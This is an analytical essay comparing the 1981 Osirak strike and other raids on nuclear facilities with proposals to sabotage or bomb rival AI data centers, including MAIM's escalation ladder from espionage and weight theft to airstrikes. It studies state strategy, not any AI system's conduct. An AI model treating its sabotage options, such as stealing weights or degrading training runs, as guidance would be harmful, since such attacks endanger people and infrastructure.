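# Strikes on isolated nuclear facilities as precedents for attacking AI compute

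## What is being compared, and why does location matter?

Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Each time, the attackers wanted to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Some writers on AI strategy expect governments to threaten a rival's data centers in much the same way, and some advise building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

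That advice may have a side effect. If a data center stands where few people live, a government that wants to bomb it has one less reason to hold back, and its threat to do so may become more believable. The nuclear strikes are the obvious place to look for evidence because the sites differed in how close they were to people and in what bombing them could release. Attacks on data centers are recent, and the main example is Iran's strikes in the Gulf in 2026.

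### Reactors, enrichment plants and data centers

A nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, estimates that a country might make one bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

A nuclear reactor is a single large, expensive object that nobody can move. When it runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which workers can later extract from the spent fuel in a separate chemical plant. Running the reactor also fills the fuel with intensely radioactive by-products. The reactor is then "hot", and bombing it could spread radioactive material over the surrounding area. Bombing it before the fuel goes in releases very little, so an attacker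 who wants to limit fallout has to strike before the reactor starts running.

The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most modern plants enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, often thousands of them. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to under 5%, while about 90% counts as weapons-grade. Because the same kind of machine can produce both, the IAEA applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. An enrichment plant holds no hot reactor fuel, and the main danger from striking one is chemical, since uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form toxic hydrogen fluoride. A country can split its centrifuges between sites, put them underground and manufacture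 more.

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers. Sadie Darbro, writing for a University of Chicago sustainability site, says a "hyperscale" data center has at least 5,000 servers and the biggest campuses cover about 1,000 acres. A frontier AI data center holds enough specialized chips to train or run the most capable models. During training, many chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. Developers plan for the largest campuses to draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about what a big nuclear reactor produces. AI compute consists of the chips, the buildings and the power supply.

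Like a reactor, such a campus is huge, costly and easy to see from orbit. But it holds thousands of copies of a machine that the owner can buy again and install somewhere else, which makes it more like a centrifuge hall. Unlike a plutonium reactor or an enrichment plant, it also does a great deal of ordinary commercial work for millions of daily users.

Data center developers are already moving away from big cities, a shift that Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) attributes to local opposition and rising utility costs in densely populated areas. *Data Center Warfare*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, predicts that the new "megacampuses" will become high-value strategic targets.

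### Where the comparison came from

The idea of bombing data centers reached a wide audience in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky called in a TIME essay for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. He proposed that governments track every AI chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country that had not joined the ban was assembling a large cluster of chips, he wrote, participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

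Two days later he clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should be ready to carry out a conventional strike even on a country that threatened to answer with nuclear weapons. He granted his critics' point that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce it would strike a non-member. But he said there were precedents, and named Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Without that raid, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

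The precedent fits less closely than this suggests. Israel acted alone and under no treaty, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to fire back. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the second difference when responding to the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One pointed out that two past airstrikes, including the Osirak raid, had led to saber-rattling and proxy conflict but no war, then conceded that with nuclear-armed states "all bets are off". Another called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal. Much of the disagreement depended on how likely people thought extinction was. That commenter put the chance of doom below 20% and thought the plan insane at those odds. Someone replied that even a 15% chance should frighten governments far more than nuclear war does.

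*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) revived the idea as a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from the claim that no major power could tolerate a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other powers would therefore have reason to wreck the project before it finished. Since AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, each power should expect this treatment and hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

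They want states to agree on a ladder of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war. Their example has five rungs:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Visible cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code |
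| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Bombing is the fourth rung of the ladder, and the authors think states will probably never need it. They write that "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary" and urge governments to get better at cyberattacks in order to avoid them. But they keep bombing as an option, and one of their recommendations makes sense only for that reason. They say states should build large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one would not put a city in the crossfire. They call this principle "city avoidance" and draw an analogy to superpowers, which deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers.

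Nuclear strategists have used "city avoidance" more often for a choice about targeting, as when US defense secretary Robert McNamara argued in 1962 for aiming at an enemy's forces and sparing its cities. Here it refers to the owner's choice of where to build a data center. Missile silos are also an imperfect precedent. The United States put most of its Minuteman missiles on thinly populated plains, but it placed Titan II silos around Tucson and Wichita. Engineers also encased silos in concrete and spaced them miles apart so that an enemy could not easily destroy them, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable and recommend formal understandings against fortifying them.

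MAD is a poor guide to how MAIM would work. Under MAD a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it pays off, as Israel did at Osirak. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this and liken MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

They call that effort "preemption", and Yudkowsky likewise wrote of destroying a data center "preemptively". Strategists usually call a strike preemptive only if it answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent. They call it preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Many lawyers accept some right to forestall an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a right to prevent a distant one. By these definitions, bombing an unfinished reactor is preventive, and so is bombing a data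 center in the middle of a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the data center example. Responding to political scientists at RAND who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they argue that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would be an imminent threat to a state's existence, so the bid for it can count as an act of war and sabotage as self-defense. Their argument holds only if the dangerous capability would follow quickly and predictably from the training run, and nobody has shown that an outside government could know this in time.

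Location matters because it affects whether a threat to strike is credible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists what a deterrent threat requires, including a line that the threatening state can monitor, the capability to act when a rival crosses it, and the will to act despite the consequences. MIRI doubts the capability because sabotage would probably delay AI development without stopping it, and it considers a government's will most doubtful when the response is an open military attack. The prospect of killing civilians is one reason a government might hesitate to strike. Moving data centers away from cities reduces that concern but leaves the danger of retaliation about the same.

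Reactions to a 2026 proposal in Washington show how large that danger looks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommends that policymakers use a simulated scenario to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) brought the proposal to a general audience. According to a Chinese-language report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, told an online event in September that the options ran from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centers, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. The arms analyst William Hartung called the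 idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit back at American bases, data centers and targets in the United States. As reported, neither man's objection depended on how many people live near a Chinese data center.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, considers the general scenario in which countries slow one another's AI work by sabotage and deterrence. It places this scenario among the futures that carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

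### Three meanings of "isolated"

People who call a site isolated may mean that it is far from a city, that hitting it would harm nobody outside the fence, or that it is hard to hit. In practice, a site can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Site isolation here means distance from population centers. It affects expected collateral harm, which is the civilian death, injury and damage that an attacker foresees before striking. The decision to strike depends on this forecast, even when it turns out to be wrong.

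The second property is the hazard that an attack would release. A hot reactor can endanger people many kilometers away, so its distance from the nearest city matters a great deal. A data center contains no comparable hazard. Its backup fuel and batteries can burn, and the people inside can die, but the physical danger falls off quickly beyond the site. Moving it from the middle of a city to the outskirts may therefore save most of the lives that relocation can save, and moving it another two hundred kilometers into the desert may add little protection. But people can depend on a data center without living near it. If hospitals or banks run on its servers, an attack could hurt people on the other side of the country.

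Physical protection is also separate from isolation, since a facility alone in a desert may have only a roof over it, while one near a large town may lie under a mountain. Burial helped shape the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants, but AI compute is harder to bury. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also consider heat from the chips a serious engineering problem. If they are right, the typical frontier data center of the next few years will be exposed wherever it is located.

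### What to ask of each strike

Four questions make the cases comparable. The first is what the decision-makers said they considered, in particular whether anyone raised civilian casualties or fallout and whether this changed the timing, the weapons or the choice of target. Records from before a strike are better evidence than later statements, since a government that has just bombed a neighbor has an incentive to stress how careful it was.

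A low death toll might be due to a remote site, but it might also be due to an attack timed for when the workers had gone home, or a reactor that held no fuel.

Retaliation is hard to trace because the struck state may respond at once or years later, directly or through allies. It may also hold back because it is weak, busy with another war, or unwilling to admit that the facility existed. Its restraint supports the case for remote siting only if the strike's low death toll was part of the reason for it.

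The last thing to compare is the program itself. The useful comparison is with what the country would have achieved without the attack, which is always partly guesswork, so counting destroyed buildings is not enough. Much depends on reconstitution, the rebuilding of a program at the same site or elsewhere, openly or in secret. A government that loses its reactor can quickly decide to spend far more on a bomb than it did before.

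## Why did Israel bomb Osirak in June 1981?

Osirak stood about 17 kilometers southeast of Baghdad, a capital of more than three million people. Jacques Rimbaud, a French construction worker, was at a café a three-minute jog from the reactor when Israeli jets bombed it on Sunday, June 7, 1981. Kroeger (1981) reported in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* that Rimbaud thought the Israelis had picked the perfect hour to limit deaths.

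The raid killed about eleven people. The toll was low mainly because Israel attacked before the reactor had ever run, and on a day when most of its foreign staff were off work. The site's distance from populated areas had little to do with it.

Iraq had bought the reactor from France in 1976, in a deal that Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Iraq had wanted a type better suited to making plutonium, but France would sell only a 70-megawatt research reactor, fueled with about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, and a much smaller training reactor. IAEA inspectors had access because Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. French staff would manage the reactor through 1989, cameras would record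 activity around the core, and France promised to withhold fuel if it found signs of misuse.

Israel thought these controls were too weak. At the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, asked why Iraq, an oil-rich country with no commercial nuclear program, needed such a large research reactor, why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when France had offered a lower grade, and why it had rushed to buy equipment for separating plutonium. These questions were fair, since according to Ramberg, Saddam Hussein repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. It is much less clear that Osirak could have supplied them.

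### From diplomacy to a cabinet vote

Israel first tried to talk France out of the sale. When that failed, it leaked alarming stories about the reactor to embarrass the French government. A campaign of sabotage and assassination followed. In April 1979, explosions hit a warehouse in La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where the reactor's core was awaiting shipment. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers. In June 1980 somebody killed Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian scientist with a leading role in the program, in a Paris hotel, and Ramberg counts two more assassinations. Historians generally attribute the campaign to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It failed to stop the project, but it may have made the reactor easier to watch, because France reportedly added the requirement for ten years of French supervision after the warehouse bombing.

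Prime Minister Menachem Begin also appealed to Washington. The US ambassador, Samuel Lewis, recounted this in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), a secret cable he sent two days after the raid. In July 1980 Begin asked Lewis to pass President Carter an emotional message urging the United States to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was too late. Lewis warned Washington at the time that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly with a conventional air strike. When Lewis brought back a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

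Lewis and Begin last discussed the subject that December. Lewis said that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, although the program went beyond Iraq's apparent needs. He added that hasty action would badly set back the prospects for peace. Then the Reagan administration took office, and neither government raised the matter again. Lewis thought this silence might have contributed to the decision to strike.

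By then Begin's cabinet had voted for the raid. *Striking First*, a RAND study by Karl Mueller and colleagues, dates Begin's own decision to the spring of 1979. Several of the most senior members of his government disagreed, including Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan, Defense Minister Ezer Weizman and Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin. Dayan and Weizman left office before the vote. On October 14, 1980, Begin convened his security cabinet. Yadin and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed, and who expected serious political damage. Ramberg quotes a popular history in which Begin vows that there will be no other Holocaust and the ministers fall silent. The cabinet voted 10 to 6 that month, so the ministers cannot all have been persuaded.

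Mueller and colleagues conclude that hawks and doves differed mainly over the international political consequences of a raid. The doves feared that the United States might cut off its aid and leave Israel without a significant ally. They thought a raid might reunite the Arab states and undo the gains of the 1978 Camp David accords with Egypt. Some worried that the Soviet Union would use the raid to justify attacking Israel's own nuclear site. Begin and Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, expected much milder reactions.

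That list omits civilian casualties, but this does not show that the ministers ignored them, because the plan they were debating already assumed a strike before the reactor started up. According to Mueller and colleagues, Israeli leaders believed that radioactive fallout from a later attack would be morally unacceptable and would do prohibitive damage to Israel's foreign relations. The prospect of killing civilians was therefore one of the political risks, and both camps already planned to avoid it. This part of the study relies heavily on a book by Shlomo Nakdimon, a journalist who had been Begin's press adviser, so some caution is warranted.

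### One year or ten?

Saguy wanted to keep looking for a diplomatic solution because he thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce enough material for a weapon. Begin acted on other intelligence reports, described in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, that Iraq could have a bomb within a year or two.

Warren Donnelly, a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, showed why estimates for the same reactor could differ so much, in a report included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). If Iraq had run Osirak as an ordinary research reactor and fooled the inspectors, it might have collected a kilogram of plutonium a year. Donnelly thought Iraq would need 10 to 30 kilograms to make one device, allowing for material tied up in laboratories and workshops. Collecting that much would have taken 10 to 30 years.

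If Iraq had instead run the reactor purely to make plutonium, it could have produced perhaps 6 to 10 kilograms a year and might have had one sophisticated bomb within two years. But Iraq would also have needed a working plant to extract the plutonium, a successful bomb design, and every other part of the bomb already built, all without anyone noticing that the reactor was running strangely. Donnelly considered this combination unlikely. The estimate of one to two years was roughly the fastest Iraq could have managed if everything had gone right.

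Iraq could also have seized the fresh fuel, two loads of which contained enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The French government said it would make the fuel radioactive enough to require handling by remote control, which would have made the uranium much harder to extract. Documents released decades later "strongly suggest" that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis about the secret French measures, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

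There was evidence on the other side too. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told the same Senate committee that Iraq was the only NPT member that appeared to be starting a program to produce clandestine material. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, replied that Richter had never inspected Osirak.

Planning for the worst case was easy to defend because a handful of bombs could have destroyed Israel, but it left very little time for alternatives to bombing to work. Opposition leader Shimon Peres learned that Begin had scheduled the raid for May 10, the day of the French presidential runoff, and wrote him a secret letter urging him to call it off. Peres expected François Mitterrand to win and saw signs that he would make the reactor militarily useless, according to Time's *Attack – and Fallout*. Begin postponed the raid. Mitterrand won, and Israel bombed the reactor four weeks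 later.

### The deadline

Two days after the raid, the Israeli government explained its timing in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981). It said that reliable sources had given two possible dates for the reactor to start running, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. Once the reactor was hot, the government said, no Israeli government could contemplate bombing it, because lethal fallout over Baghdad would hurt tens of thousands of innocent people. At a press conference that day, Begin raised the figure to hundreds of thousands. According to Time, he said he would never have proposed an attack under those circumstances.

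Begin argued that if Israel waited, it would lose its last chance to destroy the reactor without horrible casualties. Concern for the people of Baghdad thus became a reason to attack sooner. The same concern might have led a government with more faith in deterrence to let that chance pass, but Begin had already ruled out living with an Iraqi bomb.

Lewis's cable is a useful check on these public statements because he was explaining the raid privately to his superiors. Although he had not been present, he had no doubt that Sharon and the military chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, had spent months telling Begin that the chance to strike would disappear once the reactor was hot. He knew that American experts shared the Israeli view that the reactor was almost ready and needed only its remaining fuel. He found the argument that Israel had very little time to strike credible, provided one accepted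 Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years was an unacceptable risk.

Israel also had an election on June 30, and Begin expected a Labor government to be unwilling to attack. Lewis wrote that electoral considerations were "not totally absent" and that the raid may also have been a message to Syria, which was refusing to remove its missiles from Lebanon. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff, said he had information that the reactor was not as close to completion as Begin suggested. According to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*, Gur thought the strike could have waited until after the vote. French technicians later said the reactor was due to start at the end of 1981, so the deadline was real but probably several months later than Begin claimed.

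### Would the fallout have reached Baghdad?

Donnelly wrote a second report on exactly this question, dated the same month as the raid. He began with a deliberately extreme scenario. A bomb hits the core from directly above, vaporizes it and lifts the vapor high into the air while the wind is blowing toward the city. At its fullest the core would hold about 2.4 kilograms of fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms. Donnelly assumed that half of this rises in the cloud and that half of the cloud's contents fall evenly over Baghdad, which he treated as a circle 10 kilometers across:

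600 grams ÷ 78 million square meters ≈ 7.7 micrograms per square meter

To turn this into a dose, he assumed that a gram of fission products gives off about as much radiation as a gram of radium. Someone in the city would receive about 8 millionths of a roentgen per hour. At that rate, it would take some 60 million hours to receive 500 roentgens, a dose that kills about half of those exposed.

The dose figure is far too low. Donnelly called the comparison with radium a substantial simplification. In the first days after a reactor stops, a gram of fission products is thousands of times more radioactive than a gram of radium. He also counted the radiation from only one square meter of ground, although a person in a contaminated city would receive it from all around. With both errors corrected, the hypothetical cloud could have been dangerous.

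His better argument is that ordinary bombs could not have created such a cloud. The core consisted of 744 aluminum fuel plates, and a chemical explosive is unlikely to produce enough heat to vaporize them or carry the vapor high into the air. A direct hit would more probably have smashed the core and scattered radioactive pieces inside the building and perhaps a few hundred feet beyond it. A near miss might have drained the cooling water, causing the fuel to overheat and release radioactive iodine and xenon. Donnelly expected those gases to escape fairly slowly and pose no noticeable risk to Baghdad, although he left open whether small amounts of fallout could cause cancers years later. Herbert Goldstein, a physicist at Columbia University, also concluded that lethal contamination would stay close to the reactor.

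The mass death in Baghdad that Begin described was therefore very unlikely, though an attack on a running reactor would have endangered the people working there and contaminated the site. The government's statement included no calculation to support its claim, and Begin got other things wrong that week. He quoted Saddam Hussein as saying that the reactor was meant for use against Israel. Israel's foreign ministry soon told its diplomats to stop using the quotation because nobody could find the original, according to Israeli newspapers that Iraq's ambassador read out at the UN. Begin also described a secret underground chamber for making bombs. According to Time, he had probably misunderstood the reactor's "guide chamber," where physicists run experiments with neutrons.

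Fear of contamination could affect the decision to bomb even if the danger was exaggerated, and Iran seems to have shared that fear. On September 30, 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded, Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha, the nuclear center where Osirak stood, in the first air attack on a nuclear reactor. Iranian planners had conflicting reports about whether the reactor had been fueled, and they reportedly told the pilots to avoid the dome and hit the laboratories and control building. Witnesses said that at least two bombs hit the reactor anyway, but it suffered no lasting damage. Two more planes struck a power station and cut off Baghdad's electricity for about two days.

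Sharon used the mild international reaction to Iran's raid as evidence that Israel could get away with an attack. The raid also frightened off the French and Italian technicians for several months, which delayed the reactor. Lewis believed that Israel had been about to strike and shelved its plans when Iran attacked first. When the technicians returned early in 1981, Israel faced the deadline again.

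### The raid and the dead

Most of Begin's ministers learned about the raid after the planes had taken off. Eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, flew more than 1,000 kilometers, crossing Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and destroyed the reactor in about two minutes. The pilots deliberately left the smaller reactor alone.

The Israeli government said it chose a Sunday because it assumed that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be absent on the Christian day of rest. Kroeger reported that most of the technicians did have the day off, although according to another account hundreds of foreign workers were at the plant that evening. The choice of Sunday protected French and Italian staff, whose deaths would have caused Israel trouble with France and Italy, but not Iraqis, whose weekly day of rest was Friday. The hour probably helped Iraqis more, because many people would have gone home by early evening.

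The bombs killed Damien Chaussepied, a French engineer in his mid-twenties, although the government also claimed that no foreign experts were hurt. The usual death toll is ten Iraqi soldiers and Chaussepied, while *Striking First* gives nine Iraqis killed or injured and one French technician killed. Israel agreed later that year to compensate Chaussepied's family, but Blum told the Security Council that Iraq would get nothing.

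### Condemned but barely punished

On June 19, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981), calling it a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA's entire safeguards system. The Council called on Israel to refrain from further attacks and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, and said that Iraq deserved appropriate redress. The resolution imposed no sanctions and did not mention any deaths.

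The United States voted for the resolution and held back four F-16s it was about to deliver. Acting Secretary of State Walter Stoessel told senators that the reasons included Israel's use of American equipment without consulting Washington and its failure to exhaust diplomacy. He added that the administration had serious misgivings about Iraq's program and that other military supplies were still going to Israel. Syria's UN ambassador mocked the penalty as the withholding of "four F-16 lollipops." Washington was ready to release the planes in July when Israel bombed targets in Beirut, and it then held them until August. The Beirut raid killed many civilians, so it may be a better guide than Osirak to how Washington reacted to heavy casualties, although the United States was also trying to calm the fighting in Lebanon.

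Israel bombed the Osirak reactor even though IAEA inspectors had found no violations there. Eklund told the agency's board that the raid was also an attack on safeguards. The board condemned it on June 12, and in September the agency's member states voted to suspend technical assistance to Israel but rejected a proposal to expel it.

Iraq did not hit back, and its military weakness is enough to explain why. Its army was fighting Iran, and an Iranian raid on a western Iraqi air base that April had damaged or destroyed several of the long-range bombers it might have sent against Israel. The low death toll may also have made it easier to do nothing. Iraq took its case to the Security Council, where the Philippine delegate praised its "admirable restraint." Saddam Hussein punished his own side, executing the head of the western air defense zone and senior officers under him. When Iraq fired missiles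 at Israel in 1991, its aim was to draw Israel into the war over Kuwait and split the coalition against Iraq.

Events over the following months favored the hawks, as American aid continued and Egypt kept to its peace treaty. Mueller and colleagues think that Begin's energetic public defense of the raid helped soften the American response. The doves might well have been right if the raid had killed thousands of people in Baghdad.

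Begin wanted other governments to expect more such raids. The June 9 statement ended with a promise that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* describes this policy, the Begin Doctrine, as a lasting principle of Israeli strategy. Yemen's ambassador was already using the phrase at the UN on June 16, warning that if the world accepted the doctrine, any country could attack any other and call it self-defense.

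Begin expected Iraq to build another reactor, and he predicted that every future Israeli government would destroy it "before it becomes operational." Such a strike would have again come before start-up, the timing that kept the death toll low in 1981. But Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment, so Israel no longer had a single reactor to watch or a start-up date by which it had to strike.

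## Did the Osirak raid delay Iraq's bomb or speed it up?

Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputes the conventional wisdom that Israel's raid delayed Iraq's bomb. He cites Dick Cheney and Ehud Barak as examples of that view. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, and Cheney, then US defense secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. In 2002 Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid had caused a delay of as much as 15 years.

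The dispute is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. When Iraq could have a bomb depended on when it began a serious effort and how long the work took. A raid can alarm a government into starting sooner, but it can also prolong the work by destroying equipment, and the Osirak raid may have done both.

### What an intact reactor could have made

Osirak's highly enriched fuel contained so little uranium-238 that it would have produced hardly any plutonium by itself. To make more, Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in and around the core. Estimates of the plutonium yield vary widely. Most of those below come from Reiter's survey. Another is from *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) by Hans Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department (Tamuz was the Iraqi name for the reactor). The highest is from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers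 the best argued.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a blanket of uranium around the core |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg |
| An IAEA official | Enough for one bomb every four years |
| France | About 4 kg |
| Israel | About 8 kg |
| Gruemm, for the best possible arrangement | About 8 to 16 kg |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg |

Gruemm's figure depends on conspicuous changes to the reactor. His best arrangement would have used several full loads of fuel a year, all supplied by France. The core sat in a pool of water, where an inspector could see whether anyone had rearranged it. The CIA thought Iraq would have had trouble adding a uranium blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up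 to 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool.

The French staff also filed daily reports. Reiter quotes Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, as saying that Iraq could not have separated plutonium in its Italian-built laboratories without the foreign staff knowing. In *Osirak and International Security* (1981), Fainberg concluded that the raid had not made Israel safer and had weakened safeguards.

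Richter, who had resigned from the IAEA to testify, thought Iraq could have "thwarted" the agency, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi Plutonium Switch*. In *Testimony from a Former Safeguards Inspector* (1981), he noted that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Inspectors had to give notice and had limited authority, and Iraq might have moved material to buildings they could not enter. Gruemm replied that Richter had accepted that the agency would notice missing fuel and had ignored how visible plutonium production would be.

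Some of the skeptics' complaints were valid. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid. When they returned in January 1981, they worked at night during a wartime blackout, partly by flashlight, although they accounted for all the fuel. The planned cameras would have covered the time between visits once the reactor was running, but the IAEA and Iraq had not yet drawn up the detailed rules.

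Iraq could also have stopped cooperating. Yuval Ne'eman, an Israeli physicist, pointed out that a country could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Gruemm took this seriously and wrote that detection deters a government only if it expects consequences.

One consequence would have been the loss of French fuel. France had also developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7%, which could not be used directly in a bomb. Iraq had refused Caramel in the late 1970s, and France had backed down, largely because the fuel was not yet ready for sale. By December 1981, France had decided to supply only Caramel to a rebuilt reactor. The raid may have made France firmer on this, but Reiter finds no solid evidence that it did, and President Mitterrand already favored tighter nuclear export controls when he took office that May.

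Reiter gives three reasons to doubt that the raid delayed Iraq's bomb by much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried to make any, and the attack may have increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb. The second reason depends on French supervision, so it is more convincing for the 1980s than for the years after 1989, when the French were due to leave.

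### What Saddam wanted before the raid

Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the wrecked reactor in 1982, said Iraq's nuclear program had been peaceful until Israel attacked it. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* quotes him alongside Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who remembered being certain the work had no military purpose. Khadduri said the bombing made him and his colleagues angry enough to work on a weapon.

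Both men could judge the equipment, but they were less able to judge Saddam's intentions. After invading in 2003, American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records, including recordings of Saddam's private meetings. Hal Brands and David Palkki drew on these records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) and found that he had wanted nuclear weapons since at least the late 1970s, largely for offensive reasons.

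In a 1978 speech, Saddam told military officials that Arab armies advancing on Israel would have to stop if Israel threatened them with a nuclear bomb. If Iraq had one too, he thought, neither side would dare use it. The Arab states could then fight a long conventional war and use their larger populations to retake the land Israel had occupied in 1967. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), Brands and Palkki say that Saddam's own words make a far more persuasive case for preventive action than Israeli officials made at the time.

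These records make it hard to call Saddam's aims peaceful, but they do not show that he expected to get a bomb from Osirak. At a meeting in March 1979, he proposed pressing the Soviet Union to supply "one weapon." Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to break Iraq's NPT commitments and build a bomb. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability other insiders have challenged.

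The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to study the scientists' work. She concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist," but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. USC Dornsife quotes her describing the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized." In her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), she writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it ever acquired a better plutonium reactor that the IAEA did not inspect.

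If she is right, Israel correctly suspected that the reactor was connected to a bomb, but was wrong about how soon Iraq might build one.

### The secret program

In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979. Iraqi scientists later said Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar advised against leaving the NPT, since that would look like an admission. Iraq could stay in the treaty, let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and build a weapons program elsewhere.

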